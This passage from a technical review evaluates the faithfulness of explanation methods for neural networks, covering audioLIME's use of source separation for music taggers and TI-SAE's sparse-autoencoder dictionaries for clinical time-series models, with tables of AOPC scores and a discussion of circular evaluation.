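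Absolute values cause a different problem with frequencies. If an attribution alternates between positive and negative at 10 Hz, its absolute value peaks 20 times a second, so the evidence seems to lie at 20 Hz. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on the flickering-light recordings by altering the signal at half of each indicated frequency, and the scores of several methods that use absolute values improved. This would explain why the signed gradient scored best for frequency bands but not for electrodes or time windows.

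AIM creates its adversarial copy from gradients, which gives gradient-based attributions a built-in advantage, just as masking gives one to occlusion. It is unclear whether AIM therefore favours them over all other methods. The audio and EEG experiments can't show this, because every method they tested used gradients. The image results suggest there is no strong bias, since Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients, had an ABC of 0.522, against 0.362 for plain gradients and 0.404 for SmoothGrad. A direct test would add occlusion and Shapley values on signals with known evidence.

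Even a small change can move an input outside the model's distribution, and *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that no method that alters samples can rule this out. Adversarial copies are a clear case, since an algorithm searches specifically for changes that the model handles badly.

### Which units to rank

F-Fidelity and AIM both take the choice of units as given. F-Fidelity comes closest to offering guidance, because its score can indicate how large an explanation should be. While the top s elements are all equally important, increasing s removes more of them and raises the score. Once the 10% limit on removal applies, increasing s only mixes in less important elements, and the score falls. In images where digits filled 10 to 25% of the area, the score levelled off or began to fall when s was near the digit's true share. But the theory assumes that the elements fall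 into groups of equal influence and gives no reason to prefer pixels over superpixels or time steps over windows.

With AIM, the choice of units can change which attribution method scores higher, even when the filler stays the same. For EEG electrodes, SmoothGrad-Squared had an ABC of 0.137 and plain gradients had 0.002. For frequency bands in the same recordings, SmoothGrad-Squared had 0.152 and plain gradients had 0.258. Anyone choosing an attribution method for an EEG network therefore has to decide first whether the explanation should be about scalp locations or frequency bands.

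## Music and hospital records: units obtained by separation or learning

A singer's voice and a failing kidney are natural units for explaining what a network detects in a song or a hospital record, but neither has a border in the data along which it can be cut out. Another model has to recover them first, much as independent component analysis recovers sources from an EEG. For music, that model is a source separator, which uses no information from the network being explained. For hospital records, it is a dictionary learned from the network's internal states.

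### Why rectangles don't fit music

Early methods for explaining music networks treated spectrograms as images because they look like them. SLIME, a version of LIME for audio, cuts a spectrogram into rectangles of time and frequency. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) objects that sounds overlap without hiding each other, and that a single sound can occupy several separate parts of a spectrogram.

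Suppose a bass plays a note at 110 Hz while a singer holds one at 220 Hz. Each also produces multiples of its basic frequency:

bass: 110, 220, 330, 440, 550, 660 Hz and so on

voice: 220, 440, 660 Hz and so on

Every frequency in the voice is also present in the bass, so no set of rectangles can remove the voice and keep the bass intact. For example, a rectangle around 440 Hz removes some of both and leaves the rest of the voice at 220 and 660 Hz.

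Their method, audioLIME, uses whole sources as units instead:

1. A separation program splits the recording into sources such as voice, drums, bass and piano. The user can also cut each source into stretches of time.
2. audioLIME mixes different selections of these pieces and runs the network on each mix. The replacement rule is silence.
3. It fits LIME's linear formula to the outputs, which gives each piece an attribution.

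Four uncut sources allow only 16 mixes, so the program can test them all and avoid the sampling noise that made LIME unstable on scanned pages. A song without its drums also sounds like music. Rectangular masks may have a different advantage in audio, because some audio networks train with SpecAugment, which blanks out stretches of time and bands of frequency. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) gives this as one reason why masking methods from vision need separate study in audio.

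Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on 100 songs by giving two music taggers only the top-ranked pieces of each song. The taggers produced the original tag more often with audioLIME's pieces than with SLIME's pieces or randomly chosen ones. The comparison matched the number of pieces but not the amount of sound in them, so part of the advantage over SLIME may come from larger pieces.

Rectangles also did poorly in a test where the cause of the network's prediction was known. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) made small changes to music that reversed a network's prediction of whether someone was singing. They used LIME to find the three most important of 20 rectangles, then applied only the changes inside those three to the original music. This reversed 21 to 53% of the predictions, depending on the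 setting. Choosing the rectangles with the largest changes nearly always worked better, so LIME had missed better sets. The test is somewhat unfair to LIME, which had removed everything in a rectangle, including the music, rather than only the changes. It also doesn't show that sources would have done better.

### A planted drum track

The audioLIME paper *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) reports a more convincing test. Networks were trained to distinguish guitar from piano on mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The networks learned to detect drums instead, so when the drums were moved to the piano mixes, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 12.6%. In mixes that also had strings, it fell from 99.2% to 4.6%.

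When these networks misclassified a piano as a guitar, audioLIME ranked the drums first in more than 99% of cases. This held whether audioLIME used the original recording of each instrument or the output of a separator. On untrained networks, the top-ranked source was random, as it should be.

This is good evidence that audioLIME can expose a shortcut, but this shortcut was about as easy to find as possible, because it was one whole source and the networks relied on it almost completely. Haunschmid and colleagues did not systematically test how separation quality affects the explanations, and left that to future work.

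### When the separation is imperfect

Suppose a separator leaves a tenth of each source in the other:

estimated voice = 0.9 · voice + 0.1 · drums

estimated drums = 0.1 · voice + 0.9 · drums

A network outputs 1 if it detects any voice louder than a twentieth of the original level, and 0 otherwise. It ignores drums.

| Sources in the mix | Output, true sources | Output, estimated sources |
|---|---|---|
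| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Voice only | 1 | 1 |
| Drums only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With the true sources, a linear formula fitted with equal weight on all four mixes gives the voice an attribution of 1 and the drums 0. With the estimated sources, it gives each 0.5, because the leak makes the drum track a second copy of the evidence, like the dog's reflection in the window.

Real separators leak sound from one source into another's track. *Source Separation for A Cappella Music* (2025) compared two models on recordings in which some of the singers were absent. One often left traces of other voices in tracks that should have been silent. The other kept those tracks quieter but produced more artefacts, which are distortions created by the separation itself.

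Artefacts can change a model's output even when people can't hear them. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) shows a recording of speech in which an imperceptible change in amplitude and a small spike of noise changed a network's classification from "calm" to "sad". audioLIME could attribute the effect of a similarly small artefact to a missing instrument.

Keeping only one source is also a doubtful test of sufficiency. In *BASS* (2026), audio language models did worse on most musical tasks with separated vocals than with the full mix. The paper concludes that the mix contains richer information, but damage from the separation could also explain the worse results.

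The separator's output may depend on the length of the excerpt. *Beyond SDR* (2026) describes measuring this by separating the same five seconds on their own, within 15 seconds, within 30 seconds and within the full track. Anyone using sources as units should report the excerpt length as well as the separation program, since both help define the unit.

Speech from one speaker has no separate sources to perturb, and *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) notes that audioLIME does not carry over to emotional speech of this kind. Even with several sources, audioLIME can show that the voice mattered but not whether the network used its pitch, rhythm or words. *MusicLIME* (2024) adds some detail by dividing the sources into time segments and treating the words of the lyrics as additional units, but the resulting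 units are even harder to compare in size.

*AnomSep* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of faithfulness by building the explanation into the detector. Its security monitoring system separates unusual sounds from the normal sounds of a place, then uses the energy of the separated unusual sound as its alarm score. A guard who plays that sound hears exactly what set the score. Ordinary speech that leaks into the "unusual" track can still cause a false alarm. The design also can't explain an existing network.

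### A dictionary of clinical patterns

A hospital record is a list of events, each with a time, a variable and a value, such as a creatinine level of 2.14 at hour 24. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.) Doctors usually look for patterns across several variables and hours rather than interpreting one value alone.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, try to recover such patterns from the network that makes the predictions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Their version, TI-SAE, works like this:

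1. Freeze the trained prediction network, run it on a record, and arrange its internal values in a grid with a cell for each hour and variable.
2. Calculate how active each of 1,280 dictionary entries is at each hour. An entry can draw on at most five variables.
3. Place four soft time windows, called islands, on each entry's activity.
4. Keep 128 of the 5,120 windows and rebuild the grid from them, using at most three variables per entry. Training reduces the difference from the original grid.
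5. Freeze the dictionary and train a separate selector to find the windows that matter for each prediction.

The activity in step 2 is

activity(t) = max(0, Σᵥ wᵥ · (hₜᵥ · d) + b)

where hₜᵥ is the list of internal values for variable v at hour t, d is the pattern the entry responds to, wᵥ is the weight of the variable and b is a constant. The sum includes only variables with a measurement at that hour. Each window has the shape of a bell curve:

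window(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

A window centred at hour 24 (μ) with a width of 3 hours (σ) gives activity full weight at hour 24, 61% at hour 27 and 14% at hour 30. The weight falls gradually, so the window has no sharp border that could split an episode.

One entry is active when creatinine and urea rise and urine output falls. Patients in whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying. Other entries are less coherent. One for acid building up in the blood also includes a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often had both.

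Yeo and colleagues used 48-hour intensive care records, covering 28,626 stays from the MIMIC-III database and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. They trained networks to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than seven days. They explained five kinds of network, or backbones. Two are "discrete" transformers, which sort each measurement into a bin. One of these two was pretrained to forecast later values. STraTS and HyMaTE process the raw numbers, and BAT works directly on the grid of hours and variables.

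### The ranking under three replacement rules

The faithfulness test removes single events, not dictionary entries. TI-SAE's entries are therefore explanation units only, and their importance has to be converted into a number for each event. The researchers altered up to half of the events under three rules:

- **Nearest value:** use the same patient's nearest measurement of that variable in time.
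- **Deletion:** drop the event from the record.
- **Median:** use the variable's median in the training data.

The main test replaces a value with the one before it because this produces the most realistic records. But if creatinine is 1.82 at hour 20 and 2.14 at hour 24, replacing the second value with the first still leaves a record of failing kidneys, so the rule tests the details of a pattern more than its presence.

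The table shows AOPC averaged over the three tasks and both databases. Each cell gives TI-SAE's score, then the best score of any other method. TSR is based on gradients, DynaMask learns a mask for each patient, and Cluster-TCAV groups similar internal states.

| Backbone | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | **0.086** / 0.063 (TSR) | **0.197** / 0.191 (attention) | 0.092 / **0.100** (integrated gradients) |
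| Discrete, pretrained | **0.076** / 0.054 (TSR) | **0.071** / 0.069 (Cluster-TCAV) | 0.071 / **0.086** (integrated gradients) |
| HyMaTE | **0.097** / 0.062 (TSR) | 0.118 / **0.143** (attention) | **0.099** / 0.098 (integrated gradients, TSR) |
| BAT | **0.043** / 0.037 (TSR) | 0.074 / **0.100** (TSR) | 0.038 / **0.071** (TSR) |
| STraTS | 0.016 / **0.071** (TSR) | 0.067 / **0.252** (DynaMask) | 0.015 / **0.106** (integrated gradients) |

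TI-SAE ranks first on four of the five backbones under nearest-value replacement, on two under deletion and on one under median replacement. Its three first places under deletion and median replacement are all within the margin of error. The paper's summary that TI-SAE is the most faithful method on four of five backbones therefore holds only for its main rule, nearest-value replacement.

With that rule, TI-SAE scores clearly higher than integrated gradients on the discrete backbone (0.086 against 0.060) but lower on STraTS (0.016 against 0.067). With the median rule, TI-SAE scores 0.015 on STraTS, which is below the random baseline of 0.025.

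Gradient methods probably do well under the median rule because Yeo and colleagues also calculated integrated gradients and TSR relative to each variable's median. They chose this reference because it gave those methods better scores. The attribution and the test therefore measure almost the same thing, as gradients and adversarial fillers do in AIM.

STraTS fails for a different reason. It repeatedly averages each cell's internal values with new ones, so the cells become increasingly alike and TI-SAE has little to separate. When the researchers replaced this averaging and retrained the network to predict death on MIMIC-III, TI-SAE's AOPC rose from 0.015 to 0.044. Integrated gradients scored 0.048 and TSR 0.050 on the same altered network, so TI-SAE became competitive but still scored below both.

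The soft time windows contribute almost nothing to these scores. When the discrete backbone was used to predict death on MIMIC-III, removing the windows lowered AOPC only from 0.149 to 0.145, while letting each dictionary entry use all the variables lowered it to 0.061. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, without windows or short lists of variables, reached 0.155 once its selector received information about the variables. Yeo and colleagues accept that the faithfulness gain doesn't require their design and that the windows mainly make the dictionary readable. The phases in event logs had a similar effect.

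### What the clinicians judged

A language model named the dictionary entries, and four clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 of the names. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, although they agreed only moderately on individual names. The clinicians saw the same variables and patient examples as the language model, so their ratings show that the names fit the patterns, but not that the prediction network relies on those patterns.

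The entries' clinical coherence also comes partly from training, which penalised entries that mixed variables from different organ systems, according to a list supplied by the researchers. With this penalty, 91.9% of entries had at least two variables from one system, against 36.9% without it. But the penalty also lowered AOPC, a faithfulness score, from 0.184 to 0.149.

In a second test, the clinicians compared two explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model had written one from TI-SAE's entries and the other from integrated gradients. By majority vote, TI-SAE's text identified clinical concepts better in 39 cases and worse in 4. On faithfulness, which here meant only that the text matched the attribution behind it, each text was rated better in 4 cases and the other 42 were ties.

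Most of TI-SAE's advantage came from the names. Without them, a language model acting as judge preferred TI-SAE's concepts in 24 cases and integrated gradients in 23. When another language model first grouped the events from integrated gradients into concepts, the judge preferred integrated gradients 39 to 11. A fluent summary can evidently make single events read like clinical concepts without a learned dictionary.

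### Are learned units circular?

Fitting units to a model is not circular in itself, because an explanation is supposed to describe the model. The danger is that the fit also determines the score. audioLIME largely avoids this, since its separator never sees the tagger, just as SLIC never sees the image classifier. TI-SAE's selector, by contrast, learns from the prediction network by minimising two quantities:

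(z_keep − z)²

max(0, δ − c · (z_all − z_drop))

Here z is the network's output, and the other three outputs come from the selected windows alone, all the windows, and the windows left after dropping the selected ones. The sign c gives the direction of the prediction, and δ is the drop required to avoid a penalty. The first quantity is a form of sufficiency and the second a form of comprehensiveness, so the selector is trained on quantities closely related to the scores later used to evaluate it, while integrated gradients is not.

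The AOPC results are still informative. Training removes parts of the internal states, while the test alters events in the record and runs the whole network again, so success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other. With STraTS, TI-SAE failed the test. Training the selector directly on the internal states, without a dictionary, gave an AOPC of only 0.038 instead of 0.149, so the training objective alone can't explain the result. AOPC fell only to 0.130 when the same dictionary and selector were used without retraining on later patients from MIMIC-IV, although both databases come from the same hospital.

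The circularity is stronger in the one experiment that removes dictionary entries, because the selector had trained on nearly the same operation. For 500 patients, Yeo and colleagues deleted entries from the rebuilt internal states and measured the change in the predicted probability of death. Deleting the 26 top-ranked entries changed it by 0.170, clearly more than the 0.099 from deleting 26 at random from the selected set.

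Such a test also can't detect evidence that the dictionary lacks. Suppose a network's score of 3 consists of 2 from failing kidneys and 1 from a drug that no entry represents. The rebuilt states give a score of only 2, and deleting the kidney entry reduces it to 0. The explanation seems complete, although it accounts for only two thirds of the real score. Haunschmid and colleagues tried to fix this in music by keeping whatever the separator had left out as an extra source, so that the sources together reproduced the recording exactly. In their experiments the leftover was negligible. TI-SAE could also treat its reconstruction error as an extra unit.

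Using TI-SAE's entries as scoring units for other methods would be worse still, because those methods would be scored on windows fitted for a different explanation. The entries also change when the dictionary is retrained. Across training runs, 77% of matched entries shared at least two of their three main variables, but the selectors were much less consistent about which entries mattered. Two laboratories would therefore need the same trained dictionary, not just the same settings.

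Researchers could plant a shortcut to get a test that neither the dictionary nor the selector can influence. They would add a harmless artificial measurement to the records of patients who died, train a network on the records, and confirm that its predictions depend on the measurement. They could then check whether the dictionary has an entry for the measurement and whether the selector ranks that entry first, as audioLIME did with the drums.
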